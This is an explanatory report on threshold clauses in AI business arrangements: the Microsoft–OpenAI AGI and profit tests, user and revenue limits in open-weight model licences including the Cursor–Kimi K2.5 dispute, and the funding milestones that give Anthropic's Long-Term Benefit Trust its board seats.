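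Accounts conflict on what Microsoft's executives thought of the clause. Holmes and colleagues report that they had few reservations about it in 2019. Landymore, in *Nonsensical Benchmark Hacking*, relays the account of the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources, who said that some executives had never wanted the clause and thought it "arbitrary and unenforceable". They agreed to it because Microsoft was so far behind in AI. Both accounts could be true of different executives. But the sources were speaking in 2025, when Microsoft was trying to get rid of the clause and had an interest in calling it unenforceable.

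### The addition of sufficient AGI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). After the 2023 investment, Microsoft had much more to lose if its rights could end under a vague definition applied by a board it did not control. As part of that deal, the companies added a second test called "sufficient AGI". The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, which summarises reporting by The Information, explains that the test was whether OpenAI's technology could generate the maximum profits its investors were entitled to.

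The $100 billion threshold was the sum of the early investors' return caps, according to documents that OpenAI gave investors and The Information described in December 2024. Microsoft's part was $92 billion in 2023, according to The Decoder. If the two figures refer to the same date and the same investors, most of the threshold was what Microsoft could receive, and everyone else's share was about $8 billion.

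That figure matches the target return in the Microsoft planning documents that came out at the trial, according to Mint's *OpenAI and Microsoft cap revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion*. A target may differ from a legal maximum, but The Information had already reported the same number as Microsoft's maximum, so the most likely explanation is that Microsoft planned to earn everything its cap allowed.

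The test therefore depended on whether OpenAI could repay its backers in full as well as on whether its technology was extremely valuable. The amount required depended on how much the backers had invested and what multiple they had negotiated. If Microsoft had invested another $5 billion with a cap of six times its investment, the threshold would have risen by $30 billion, although the technology needed to replace human workers would have been the same.

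The threshold could also rise without new investment. The Decoder noted in 2025 that Microsoft's figure had risen above $92 billion. If the reported 20% annual increase in OpenAI's caps applied to Microsoft, the first increase would have raised its figure to about $110 billion.

Using the investors' maximum makes some sense, because once investors have received everything they are due, they have no further financial claim and the nonprofit can use the technology as it sees fit. In a 2023 passage that Willison quotes, the financial columnist Matt Levine made fun of this idea by imagining OpenAI's board handing investors a cheque for their capped return, saying "bye" and going back to work for humanity.

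But the test required only that OpenAI be able to earn the money, so meeting it did not guarantee that investors would be paid. A 2018 term sheet for OpenAI LP, also among the trial exhibits, stated that the partnership could reinvest all its cash flow and did not have to make a profit. If those terms still applied in 2023, OpenAI could have met the test and then spent the proceeds on more computing.

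Investors might also have been entitled to only part of each year's profit. If they received half, OpenAI would have had to earn $200 billion to pay them $100 billion. A contract could set the threshold at either amount, but the phrase "maximum total profits to which its earliest investors [...] are entitled" fits $100 billion more naturally.

### Earned or merely achievable?

News of the financial test broke in December 2024, and many readers took it to mean that OpenAI had to make $100 billion before Microsoft's rights ended. Slashdot's *Microsoft-OpenAI Deal Defines AGI as $100 Billion Profit Milestone* described AGI as "systems generating $100 billion in profits". Thurrott concluded that the partnership would last "basically forever", because OpenAI was so unprofitable.

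The evidence favours a test of what the technology could earn. The original passage from The Information, which Willison reproduces, refers to systems with "the ability to generate" the profits. The Decoder and Landymore both add that the technology would not have to earn the money, and WIRED reported in July 2025 that evidence of future profit would be enough. The claim that the profits had to be earned comes from brief second-hand summaries.

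The clause could take effect much sooner under a test of forecast profit than under a test of profit already earned. OpenAI expected about $4 billion of revenue in 2024. Even if all of it had been profit, earning $100 billion at that rate would have taken 25 years. Under a forecast test, the company could reach the threshold while still losing money, as long as it had a system that was expected to earn enough.

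The December 2024 reports also leave some doubt about whether the financial test replaced the old definition or supplemented it. In the passage Willison quotes, AGI would be achieved "only when" OpenAI had systems able to earn the required sum, which makes profit the whole test. The Decoder describes profit as an addition to the requirement that AI outperform humans at most commercially valuable work. The 2025 accounts treat AGI and sufficient AGI as separate findings with different consequences. They are more detailed and fit the trial exhibit better, since the exhibit shows that the contract already defined AGI in 2019.

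### Who made the determination

OpenAI's board alone would decide whether the company had achieved AGI, according to WIRED. A finding of sufficient AGI also required Microsoft's agreement, but Microsoft could not unreasonably dispute it. If the companies still disagreed, they could go to court as a last resort. They did not agree to use an independent panel until October 2025.

| | AGI | Sufficient AGI |
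|---|---|---|
| Added to the contract | 2019 | 2023 |
| Question | Does a system outperform humans at most economically valuable work? | Could OpenAI's technology generate the maximum profits due to its early investors? |
| Who decides | OpenAI's board | OpenAI's board, subject to Microsoft's acceptance |
| Reported effect | Microsoft loses access to future technology | Microsoft loses its exclusive rights |

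In The Decoder's slightly different account, Microsoft had to approve the method for working out whether the technology could earn enough. The two accounts are compatible, because a flawed method would be an obvious reason to reject a finding. But the right to approve the method could be more useful to Microsoft than the right to object to the result.

Suppose OpenAI expects a new system to make a profit of $5 billion in its first year. The forecasters have to agree on how fast profits will grow, how many years to count, and whether to discount later profits, which means giving them less weight because a dollar today is worth more than a dollar in several years.

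| Growth in profit | Years counted | Discount rate | Total | Reaches $100 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% a year | 6 | none | $104 billion | Yes |
| 50% a year | 5 | none | $66 billion | No |
| 50% a year | 6 | 10% a year | $68 billion | No |
| 20% a year | 6 | none | $50 billion | No |
| 20% a year | 9 | none | $104 billion | Yes |

All five rows describe the same system in its first year. A partner that wanted to keep its rights could insist on counting five years or on discounting. Both are ordinary in business forecasting, so it would be hard to call either unreasonable. The companies would also have to decide whether to subtract the cost of training the system, and estimate how much business it would lose to competitors.

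The companies can agree on a method much more easily before the technology exists, when neither knows which choices will help it. If they waited until OpenAI had a promising system, each could calculate the result of every method before choosing one.

The board had more freedom over the AGI finding, which had no financial threshold. According to the Journal's sources, OpenAI's executives discussed declaring AGI by releasing a coding agent (an AI system that writes software on its own) that outperformed an advanced human programmer. Programming is valuable but makes up a small part of all human work, so it would be difficult to argue that such an agent met the contract's definition. Landymore notes that Microsoft could sue if it believed a declaration was in bad faith, but that this could mean a long legal battle.

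The clause also depended on OpenAI's board being independent of Microsoft. Brockman told Kahn in 2019 that Microsoft was entitled to a seat on the nonprofit's board but had not taken it. One seat would not have decided a vote, but it would have given the company with the most to lose a representative in the board's discussions. According to a lawyer for Musk, whose account of Nadella's testimony appears in California Insider, Nadella personally vetted and approved the board's new members after it dismissed and then reinstated Altman in November 2023. The lawyer was arguing that Microsoft had too much influence, so his account deserves some caution. If it is accurate, Microsoft helped choose the people who could end its rights.

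### What Microsoft would lose and keep

Accounts differ on how much Microsoft would lose once AGI arrived. Willison describes the clause as making Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology "null and void". Landymore reports a narrower loss: the partnership would end and Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's future products. On this account, Microsoft could keep using the models it already had, although they would become less valuable as OpenAI released better ones.

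Sufficient AGI had a milder effect. Microsoft would lose its exclusive rights, and OpenAI could sell its products through other cloud companies, which the contract otherwise prevented. Microsoft might still offer the same models but would have to compete with Amazon or Google for customers.

According to The Decoder, an unnamed source gave The Information a third version in December 2024, in which Microsoft would have access to any technology OpenAI developed by 2030, whether or not it was AGI. This contradicts the accounts in which a finding of AGI ends Microsoft's access to new models. It is consistent with the reported effect of sufficient AGI, because Microsoft could lose exclusivity and still have access. The source may have been describing only that part of the contract, or giving Microsoft's interpretation of it. The weight of the reporting is against this version, since Holmes and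 colleagues later reported in The Information that the board could cut off access before 2030.

Under all of these versions, Microsoft would keep its right to a share of OpenAI's profits, capped at $92 billion, because that right came from its investment, not from the licence that the clause dealt with. These payments would reduce the loss to Microsoft's shareholders if the company lost the technology, but they would do little for products such as Copilot, its AI assistant, which relied on OpenAI's models.

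Even without a finding that AGI had been achieved, Microsoft's access to new models would have expired in 2030 unless the companies extended it. A finding in 2025 would therefore have deprived Microsoft of about five years of new models, compared with about one year for a finding in late 2029.

### The bar on Microsoft's own AGI

The contract also prohibited Microsoft from developing AGI itself until 2030, according to unnamed sources in the Journal's report, which Landymore and The Decoder both relay. This term makes sense for OpenAI because Microsoft had access to its intellectual property and could have used it to build a competing system, defeating the purpose of keeping AGI out of one company's hands.

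The bar made the AGI clause riskier for Microsoft. If OpenAI's board had declared AGI in 2027 and the bar had remained in force, Microsoft would have lost access to OpenAI's new models and still have had to wait about three years before trying to build an equivalent. It could have sought models from another developer, but it would have had few alternatives if those negotiations failed.

Microsoft could still develop smaller models. It began working on cheaper alternatives, such as its Phi family, after the failure of Arrakis, an OpenAI model that was supposed to cut costs. It also hired Mustafa Suleyman, the head of the AI company Inflection. According to The Decoder, he had trouble reproducing OpenAI's models and complained for weeks that OpenAI was not meeting its contractual obligations. OpenAI shared information selectively, which made it hard for Microsoft's teams to understand methods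 such as chain of thought, in which a model works through a problem in steps before answering.

Those complaints show that a licence to use a model does not necessarily give the partner the knowledge to build the next one, even if the contract entitles it to the underlying methods. The end of the licence would hurt Microsoft more if it had learned little while the licence lasted.

The ban on building AGI had the same definition problem as the clause. Such a ban is easy to apply to a finished system that outperforms humans at most valuable work, but much harder to apply to research that might lead to one, because the same techniques improve ordinary commercial models.

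### Why the 2023 terms looked safe

When Microsoft prepared its largest investment, it had a different worry, that OpenAI would overtake it. In an April 2022 email that GeekWire describes, Nadella wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had relied on Microsoft for the operating system of its personal computer in the 1980s, and Microsoft went on to become the more powerful company in that market. Continued access to OpenAI's technology would help Microsoft avoid IBM's fate, so it mattered that OpenAI could not easily end that access.

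The $100 billion profit threshold gave Microsoft some reassurance. It was many times OpenAI's annual revenue, Microsoft had a say in whether OpenAI had met it, and by the time OpenAI did, Microsoft could expect to earn back about seven times its investment. If OpenAI did not reach the threshold, Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until they expired. But the 2019 test did not offer the same reassurance if OpenAI's board could still declare AGI without Microsoft's consent, as WIRED reported.

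OpenAI got $10 billion and kept that power. In October 2022, while OpenAI was negotiating the investment, Altman told Musk that he had needed a structure that could raise enough capital and still preserve a way to "give the AGI to humanity". The new test was a smaller concession than the headlines suggested, because OpenAI could meet it with a forecast. OpenAI's leaders also expected AGI to transform the economy, so they would have considered $100 billion a modest sum. OpenAI had argued in 2019 that AGI would be worth many times what the company owed its investors.

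The two companies could thus sign the same clause for opposite reasons. But even though they had agreed on a number, someone would still have to judge what a new technology could do. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* argues that the agreement's opacity and the sums at stake made a contractual dispute "almost inevitable".

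## User and revenue thresholds in AI model licences, 2023 to 2026

A developer that publishes a model for anyone to download has to set terms for users it doesn't know, whereas Microsoft and OpenAI negotiated their threshold with each other. The developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that the model acquires in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model or train it further without contacting the developer again. The licence sets out what users are permitted to do, and several developers have written licences whose terms depend on the user's size. Small users pay nothing, while those whose revenue or audience exceeds a stated figure have to pay, request another licence or display the model's name.

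### What happens at the threshold

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi chose a royalty for its Falcon models. Under the licence TII (2023) published that May, a company that expected to earn revenue from Falcon had to apply for permission and report each year how much of its revenue over the previous 12 months came from the model, directly or indirectly. It owed 10% of any amount above $1 million, unless TII had set a different rate. A company with $1.1 million in Falcon revenue would pay $10,000, and one with $3 million would pay $200,000. As with the windfall clause, crossing the threshold would not leave a company worse off.

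Deciding which revenue came from Falcon was difficult. A bank that added a Falcon assistant to an app would have to work out how much of its customers' fees came from the assistant. A company that used the model only to cut its own costs would apparently owe nothing, because the licence defined commercial use by the revenue it produced.

The royalty lasted less than a month for Falcon 40B, the largest model it covered. On 31 May 2023, TII's *UAE's Falcon 40B is now Royalty Free* (2023) announced a move to Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, "in response to global demand for inclusive access to AI". But TII's licence for the larger Falcon 180B, released that September, required companies to apply for a separate agreement if they wanted to host the model for others.

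Stability AI, best known for image generators, offers free access under its Community License of July 2024 to people and organisations with annual revenue below $1 million, including for limited commercial use (Stability AI, 2024). Users whose revenue exceeds that amount lose their rights under the licence immediately and must request an enterprise licence, which Stability AI may refuse. Revenue from any source counts, so a furniture maker with annual sales of $2 million is over the threshold even if it only wants a few pictures for its catalogue.

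Read literally, the clause ends "any licenses" under the agreement, which would include the right to do research. Stability AI's own summary, as quoted in *Incorrect statement on website related to Stability AI Community License*, is narrower and requires a paid licence only for companies above $1 million that use the models in commercial products or services.

Meta bases its licence threshold on users rather than revenue, and counts them only once. Any organisation with more than 700 million monthly active users in June 2023 needed Meta's permission to use Llama 2, which was released that July. Fortune (2023) described this as a move to lock out rivals. The same threshold appears in the Llama 3.2 licence on Meta's website and in the *Llama 4 Community License Agreement*.

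Because users are counted in the month before a model's release, later growth doesn't affect a company's right to use that model. Llama 4 came out in April 2025, so a company that had 600 million users in March 2025 and 900 million a year later could continue to use it for free. The company would need permission only for versions that Meta released after it had passed 700 million. A start-up can therefore build on a Llama model without worrying that it will lose the licence if it grows, whereas Stability AI's users have no such assurance.

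The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT licence, a very permissive open-source licence, with one added paragraph. That paragraph required anyone who used the model in a commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display "Kimi K2" prominently in the product's user interface. Companies of any size could use the model without paying a fee. Moonshot used the same paragraph for Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, with the name changed (Willison, 2026).

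When Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it kept the display requirement and added a much stricter term for companies that sell access to models. The table compares these licences.

| Licence | Quantity measured | Threshold | Measuring date | Affiliates | Consequence above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon, version 1.0 (2023) | Revenue attributable to the model | $1 million over 12 months | Each anniversary of TII's permission | Counted | Royalty, normally 10% of the excess |
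| Llama 4 (2025) | Monthly active users of all products | 700 million | Calendar month before release | Counted | Must request a licence from Meta |
| Stability AI Community License (2024) | All revenue | $1 million a year | Any time | Counted | Licence ends; must request another |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | Users or revenue of the product that uses the model | 100 million users or $20 million, both monthly | Not specified | Not mentioned | Must display the model's name |
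| Kimi K3 (2026), for companies that sell model access | All revenue | $20 million in total | Any 12 consecutive months | Counted | Must sign an agreement before any commercial use |
| Kimi K3 (2026), for other products | Users or revenue of the product that uses the model | 100 million users or $20 million, both monthly | Not specified | Not mentioned | Must display the model's name |

The Kimi K3 threshold for products, $20 million in monthly revenue, equals $240 million a year. That is twelve times the $20 million in annual revenue at which a company that sells model access needs an agreement.

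The choice of period also affects companies that shrink. Under the Kimi K3 wording, revenue above $20 million in any 12 consecutive months meets the threshold, so a company that passed it once could remain over it permanently. The display duty applies to products that "have" the stated users or revenue, which suggests that it ends when those numbers fall below the threshold. Stability AI's licence ends when a company reaches the threshold, and no term restores it if the company later shrinks.

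### Why count users?

Meta's clause sets its threshold in users rather than money, so it is not strictly an economic milestone clause, but it has much the same effect because a company with hundreds of millions of users is nearly always a large business. Unlike a revenue threshold, it doesn't require the parties to choose between gross and net figures or convert currencies. Large consumer companies also often announce their user numbers, even when they are private and publish no accounts.

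Meta may also care more about a rival's user numbers than its revenue, because Meta sells advertising and so competes for people's attention. A rival app can have an enormous audience before it earns much.

However, a user count can be a very poor measure of ability to pay. Suppose a messaging app has 800 million users and earns 10 cents a month from each, while a business software company has two million users who each pay $50 a month. The app's monthly revenue is $80 million and the software company's is $100 million. Only the app would need Meta's permission, but Moonshot's display requirement would apply to both because meeting either its user threshold or its revenue threshold is enough.

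A user threshold also needs a definition of a user, because someone with accounts on three of a company's apps could count once or three times. Another Stability AI licence set a threshold of 100,000 monthly users and specified that each had to be a natural person. It set a second threshold of one million requests to the model in a month, which comes closer to measuring how heavily a company relies on the model. Meta's clause does not include a similar definition, though few companies are likely to be close enough to its threshold of 700 million users for this to matter.

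### Cursor's Composer 2

The display duty came under public scrutiny in March 2026, when Anysphere, an American company many times Moonshot's size, used Kimi K2.5 without saying so. Anysphere makes Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI that lets programmers use models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which are also its competitors. Anysphere had also been developing its own models, called Composer. On 19 March it released Composer 2, which it promoted as "frontier-level coding intelligence". It attributed the improvement to its first "continued pretraining" run, in which it gave an existing model more of the broad training that comes before specialised training, but it did not name that model.

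A developer called Fynn found out within hours. He sent Cursor's traffic through his own server and saw that the app was requesting a model whose identifier included "kimi-k2p5-rl". The "rl" appears to stand for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. According to VentureBeat, the previous version of Composer had blocked this kind of interception, and Cursor soon blocked it again.

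Yulun Du, who led pretraining at Moonshot, checked Composer 2's tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces for the model, and reported that it was identical to the one in Kimi K2.5. In a post he later deleted, he wrote that he was almost certain the model was Moonshot's and was shocked that Cursor had neither respected the licence nor paid. vc.ru's *Cursor выпустил модель Composer 2* reproduces the post in Russian. According to *The Base Model Controversy Behind Composer 2* (2026), two other Moonshot employees wrote that Cursor was not authorised to use the model this way, and they also deleted their posts.

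A matching tokenizer is weaker evidence than the identifier, because a developer can copy a published tokenizer without using the rest of the model. Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, soon confirmed that Composer 2 "started from an open-source base". He added that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing used for the final model, and Cursor's own training for the rest. Co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi and promised to do so for the next model. Financial Express' *Cursor Composer 2-Kimi K2.5 controversy* reports both statements.

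On 20 March, Moonshot's official account responded very differently from the company's employees. It congratulated Cursor and said it was "proud to see Kimi-k2.5 provide the foundation". It said Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models and the tools to train them, as part of "an authorized commercial partnership".

Cursor's revenue appears to have been far above the licence's threshold of $20 million a month. Financial Express put it at more than $2 billion a year, which is about $167 million a month. *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (The Indian Express, 2026) describes the annual figure as annualised, so it may be a run rate. The interface did not display the Kimi name.

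The licence measures the revenue of the product that uses the model. It would be natural to treat the whole Cursor editor as that product, because the licence requires the model's name to appear on the product's user interface, and the editor, not Composer 2, has one. Cursor could still have argued that the product was only Composer 2, which would then have had to bring in about 12% of Cursor's sales to reach $20 million a month.

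Cursor had two better defences available. The first was that a model with so much further training is no longer a derivative work and so falls outside the licence. *The Base Model Controversy* lists this question as unresolved, but Cursor started from Moonshot's weights, so the ordinary meaning of "derivative work" counts against this defence, however much computing it added. The second was that Cursor was not relying on the public licence. A company can obtain the same model under a private contract with different terms, and The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that Cursor had a commercial licence through Fireworks.

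Moonshot's statement supports this defence but does not prove it. The companies did not disclose whether Cursor had a contract with Moonshot, or whether the contract with Fireworks waived the display duty. Du's complaint about payment makes more sense if he was thinking of a commercial contract, because the public licence required no payment. He may not have known about the arrangement with Fireworks. VentureBeat concludes that the use was commercially licensed, but that Cursor may not originally have met the attribution requirement. Both can be true if the private contract left that requirement in place.

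The public dispute ended within about two days, after a confirmation, an apology and congratulations from Moonshot. Neither company announced a payment or a change to the editor's interface, but Cursor became more open about the base model. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush named Kimi K2.5 as the starting point. The company built Composer 2.5 on the same weights in May.

By November, the Chinese origin of the model had become a bigger problem for Cursor than the licence. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anysphere told two US House committees that it planned to explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models because of geopolitical risk. This helps explain why a duty that costs no money can still be unwelcome. VentureBeat suggests that Cursor had kept quiet partly because its $29.3 billion valuation depended on looking like a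 research company, and partly because customers were increasingly wary of Chinese technology.

### Tighter terms in 2026

Four months after the Composer 2 dispute, Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a licence with the stricter term for companies that sell access to models, a business it calls "Model as a Service". This definition covers giving customers meaningful control over what goes into a model or how it is trained, for instance through a programming interface. It excludes products that embed a model in specific features, roughly as Cursor's editor does.

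The newsletter Interconnected calls the threshold of $20 million a year "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it. In effect, nearly all hosts must make a deal with Moonshot, and Interconnected expects Moonshot to get a share of their revenue. Moonshot also has good reason to want hosts. It had too little computing capacity to serve all the demand itself, and paused new subscriptions after Kimi K3's launch as a result.

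The term applies to more than hosting. If any company in a group sells model access and the group's revenue exceeds the threshold, every company in the group needs an agreement before it uses Kimi K3 commercially. For example, SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026. Because xAI sells access to its Grok models, Cursor could now need an agreement to build a product on Kimi K3, even though its own business has not changed.

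These rules have two exemptions. A company can use Kimi K3 internally without an agreement, and neither rule applies to a company that gets the model through Moonshot's own products or a "certified inference partner". The second exemption is relevant to the question the Composer 2 case left open. If Fireworks were a certified partner, a company that used Kimi K3 through it, as Cursor used Kimi K2.5, would not have to display the name. Fireworks was soon offering Kimi K3 on Microsoft's Foundry platform, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026).

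Requiring a contract may expose Moonshot to more regulation. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who argues that American courts might not let the government stop companies from downloading and using a published model. A contract with a Chinese developer is easier to prohibit. If the US put Moonshot on a sanctions list, a host that had signed an agreement with it would clearly be doing business with a sanctioned company.

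Moonshot has kept its thresholds since then. It released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, and Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports the same $20 million annual limit for companies that offer the model as a service and the same display requirement for large products. But its competitor Zhipu released GLM-5 under the plain MIT licence, which lets anyone use the model regardless of size. *The Base Model Controversy* explains that Zhipu hopes to earn money from hosted access and corporate customers once many products depend on its models.

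### Are these licences open source?

The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open source, does not accept licences with user or revenue thresholds. Its definition rules out royalties on redistribution and discrimination against any person, group or field of activity, including business. A licence that is free only for small companies does not meet that definition, however high the threshold. The OSAI Index (2025), an academic index of the openness of AI models, lists the Llama 4 licence as one that the initiative does not recognise. Willison says the paragraph added to the Kimi K2 licence does not comply with the definition either.

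The rule is this strict because developers combine software from many sources and pass it on to others. If each component had its own limit on revenue or users, a small company would have to check all of them before selling its product to a large customer, and again before being acquired by a larger company. Under a standard open-source licence, the company knows that any later user will have the same rights.

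Critics have made the same argument about particular models. In *Falcon LLM is proprietary license, while deceptfully advertised as "Open Source"*, JLouisBiz objects that a royalty is incompatible with the freedom to use software for any purpose. *Incorrect statement on website* criticises Stability AI for claiming "core open source principles" while limiting commercial use. It suggests offering each model under two licences, one open source and one for companies that want to pay for other terms.

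Part of this dispute is only about the term "open source". Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promoted Llama 2 as open source, which invited the objection. Willison credits Moonshot for consistently describing Kimi K3 as "open weight" instead. A licensor that uses that term has answered the charge of misleading people, but its users still have to track the thresholds.

The argument for thresholds is that they let a developer recover some of the cost of training from large companies without ending free use for everyone else. Once a developer has published a model, other companies can sell access to it and keep revenue that the developer might have earned. Those companies can be much larger than the developer. For example, CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026) reports that Moonshot passed $100 million in early March, when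 Cursor's revenue was about twenty times as high. If the developer would otherwise keep the weights private, even users above the threshold may be better off with a restrictive licence than with no licence at all.

That argument is stronger for Stability AI's and Moonshot's revenue terms than for Meta's clause, which lets Meta refuse a competitor however much it offers to pay. It also doesn't explain the display duty well, since publicity doesn't directly pay for training. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking sets new agentic reasoning records* suggests that Moonshot may have been worried about American companies using Chinese models without disclosing it, as Cursor later did.

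Open-source licensing can also bring in business. Interconnected reports that Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones. A developer whose threshold discouraged too many companies would risk losing the interest that open weights attract. TII evidently decided its royalty was not worth keeping, and Zhipu has tried to do without one.

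### How a licensor finds out

To enforce a threshold, a licensor has to know both that a company is using the model and that the company is large enough. Public information often shows how large a company is. Listed companies publish their revenue, and private ones often disclose it when raising money. The press reported Cursor's annual revenue, which was so far above the threshold that a 50% error would not have mattered. A licensor would find it much harder to tell whether a private American company with no published accounts earned $18 million or $22 million in a given month.

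The use of the model is easier to hide. Moonshot could not tell what Cursor was running, because the public licence did not require users to register or report anything. The proof came from an identifier that Cursor had forgotten to conceal. If Cursor had renamed the model, as Fynn jokingly advised, the tokenizer would have been a clue but not proof. Cursor never revealed which model it had used for the first Composer, and *The Base Model Controversy* describes Cursor's head of research as evasive when asked.

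A display duty is particularly hard to enforce because leaving out the Kimi name is a breach only if the product uses Kimi, and outsiders would have learned that from the name.

Some licensors ask companies to identify themselves. Stability AI requires commercial users to register, and TII required them to apply for permission and then report their revenue every year. These requirements work for companies that intend to comply, but not for those that never register. TII's licence also gave it no right to inspect companies' books, so it had to trust the figures they reported. The Kimi K3 licence contains neither a reporting duty nor a right of inspection.

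Hosting companies are a better source of information. A host knows who its customers are, which models they use and how much, and its contract with the developer can require it to share this. In the Composer 2 case, Fireworks must have known that Cursor was using Kimi K2.5, even if Moonshot's researchers did not. Hosts are also easy to find, because they advertise the models they offer. On the day Moonshot released the Kimi K3 weights, Willison found seven providers on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access. By requiring agreements from hosts, Moonshot can monitor a small number of companies instead of everyone who downloads the model.

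A developer cannot see how a company uses model weights on its own computers. It would have to learn of a breach through a technical slip, a former employee or court-ordered disclosure in a lawsuit. A large company may still comply, because a buyer or investor examining its software could discover the breach and endanger a sale worth far more than the licence would cost, but smaller companies near the threshold face less risk.

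## Board seats and shares tied to funding, share price and market value, 2023 to 2026

A licensor may never learn that a user has passed a revenue threshold, but a company can hardly overlook a milestone that obliges it to issue shares or give up board seats. Anthropic used such a milestone to give outsiders control of its board as it raised money. The chipmaker AMD has used others to reward a customer if AMD's share price rises, and the carmaker Tesla has done the same for its chief executive if Tesla's rises.

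### How Anthropic's trust gains board seats

Stockholders normally have the exclusive right to elect, remove and sue a company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* points out that being a public benefit corporation does not make Anthropic's directors accountable to the public. The company therefore created what it calls a different kind of stockholder, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Its five trustees hold special shares, called Class T, which have almost no monetary value but let them elect and remove some of the directors.

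Anthropic wrote an early version of the Trust into its first investors' documents in 2021. It set up the current version in May 2023, when its third large funding round closed, and gave the investors in that and later rounds their own board seat.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), by the lawyers who helped design the Trust, describes how the trustees would first elect one of the company's five directors, then two, and finally three, as time passed or the company met fundraising milestones.

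The exact terms are in Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, which sets out the rights of each class of shares. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 blog post by someone who obtained a copy from the state of Delaware, examines these terms, and a reader's comment on the post quotes the final milestone. Under that milestone, the Trust would gain the right to elect a majority of directors on 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion in total, whichever came first.

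Anthropic made the transfer gradual partly to leave time to correct mistakes in an experimental structure. It also expected to need more checks as its effect on society grew.

The amount a developer has raised is a rough proxy for that effect on society. Developers spend much of their funding on computing, so a company that has raised $6 billion can usually train more powerful models than one that has raised $100 million. Funding doesn't measure how dangerous those models are, but a funding threshold is far easier to apply than the profit test in the Microsoft and OpenAI contract, because it requires no forecast and the total raised can't fall after passing the threshold.

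The board had some reason to delay making the determination, because its majority would then pass to the Trust's appointees. However, it could hardly avoid reaching the threshold without turning down money that Anthropic needed, and the 2027 date limited how much it could gain by waiting.

### The wait for a majority

According to the post and its comments, the Trust could elect two of the five directors from July 2024 and three from November 2024. Counting back eight months from November puts the board's determination in March 2024, when Amazon invested another $2.75 billion. The funding milestone thus gave the Trust the right to elect a majority about two and a half years earlier than the deadline would have.

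Outsiders would have had trouble working this out. The commenter who quoted the milestone also listed Anthropic's publicly reported investments, which added up to only about $5.3 billion by March 2024, so the board must have counted money that the list left out. Such details no longer mattered by June 2026, when the threshold was only about 4% of the $141.1 billion that Anthropic had raised according to the listing documents quoted by thezvi.

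Filling the seats took longer.

| Directors the Trust could elect | Right began | Seats filled |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 2023, with a first election planned for September | Jay Kreps, announced in May 2024 |
| Two of five | July 2024 | Reed Hastings, May 2025 |
| Three of five, later four of seven | November 2024 | Majority reached with Vas Narasimhan, April 2026 |

When Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the Trust now made up a majority. That was about 17 months after the Trust gained the right to appoint a majority. The board had meanwhile grown from five seats to seven, so a majority required four directors instead of three.

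Four of the Trust's five original trustees have left. Jason Matheny left in December 2023 and Paul Christiano in April 2024, and a commenter on the certificate post later criticised the Trust for not having replaced them. Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson have since stepped down, leaving the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, as the only original trustee. In a statement published by Anthropic, Shah credits Bahl and Robinson with helping to appoint Kreps and Hastings.

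Trustees can delay choosing directors even after a milestone gives them the right to do so. A warrant holder who delays risks losing money, but trustees lose nothing personally by leaving a seat empty. The public may lose the oversight that the seat was meant to provide.

Commentators also disagree about the directors they have chosen. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes Anthropic's governance as weak, opaque and influenced by investors, and says that at least one of the Trust's directors has no visible focus on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). thezvi makes the milder criticism that the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Its directors do have other relevant experience. Narasimhan has overseen the approval of more than 35 medicines in a heavily regulated industry, and now sits on the board's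 safety and risk committee.

### Can stockholders undo the arrangement?

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that the Trust's rights might mean little, because stockholders could change them. The post relied on the lawyers' own account. As Morley and colleagues explain, Anthropic can amend the arrangement in three ways:

- The trustees and the stockholders can agree on a change.
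- The trustees and the directors can agree on one, but only until the Trust has the right to elect a majority of the board.
- A large enough majority of stockholders can make a change without the trustees' consent.

Only the last of these threatens the Trust, and how serious the threat is depends on the size of the majority required. Anthropic said in 2023 that the required majority would grow as the Trust gained power. It did not give the figures then, but they are in the certificate.

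| Route | Before November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All voting shares together | 75% | 85% |
| Separate votes by group: founders | More than 50% | 75% |
| Separate votes by group: first-round investors | More than 50% | 50% |
| Separate votes by group: other preferred stock with votes | More than 50% | 75% |

Stockholders can use either route, but the second requires the stated share of each of the three groups. Preferred stock is the kind investors in private companies usually hold. If the founders and the first-round investors favoured a change, investors with just over a quarter of the remaining preferred votes could now block the second route, whereas before November 2025 they would have needed half.

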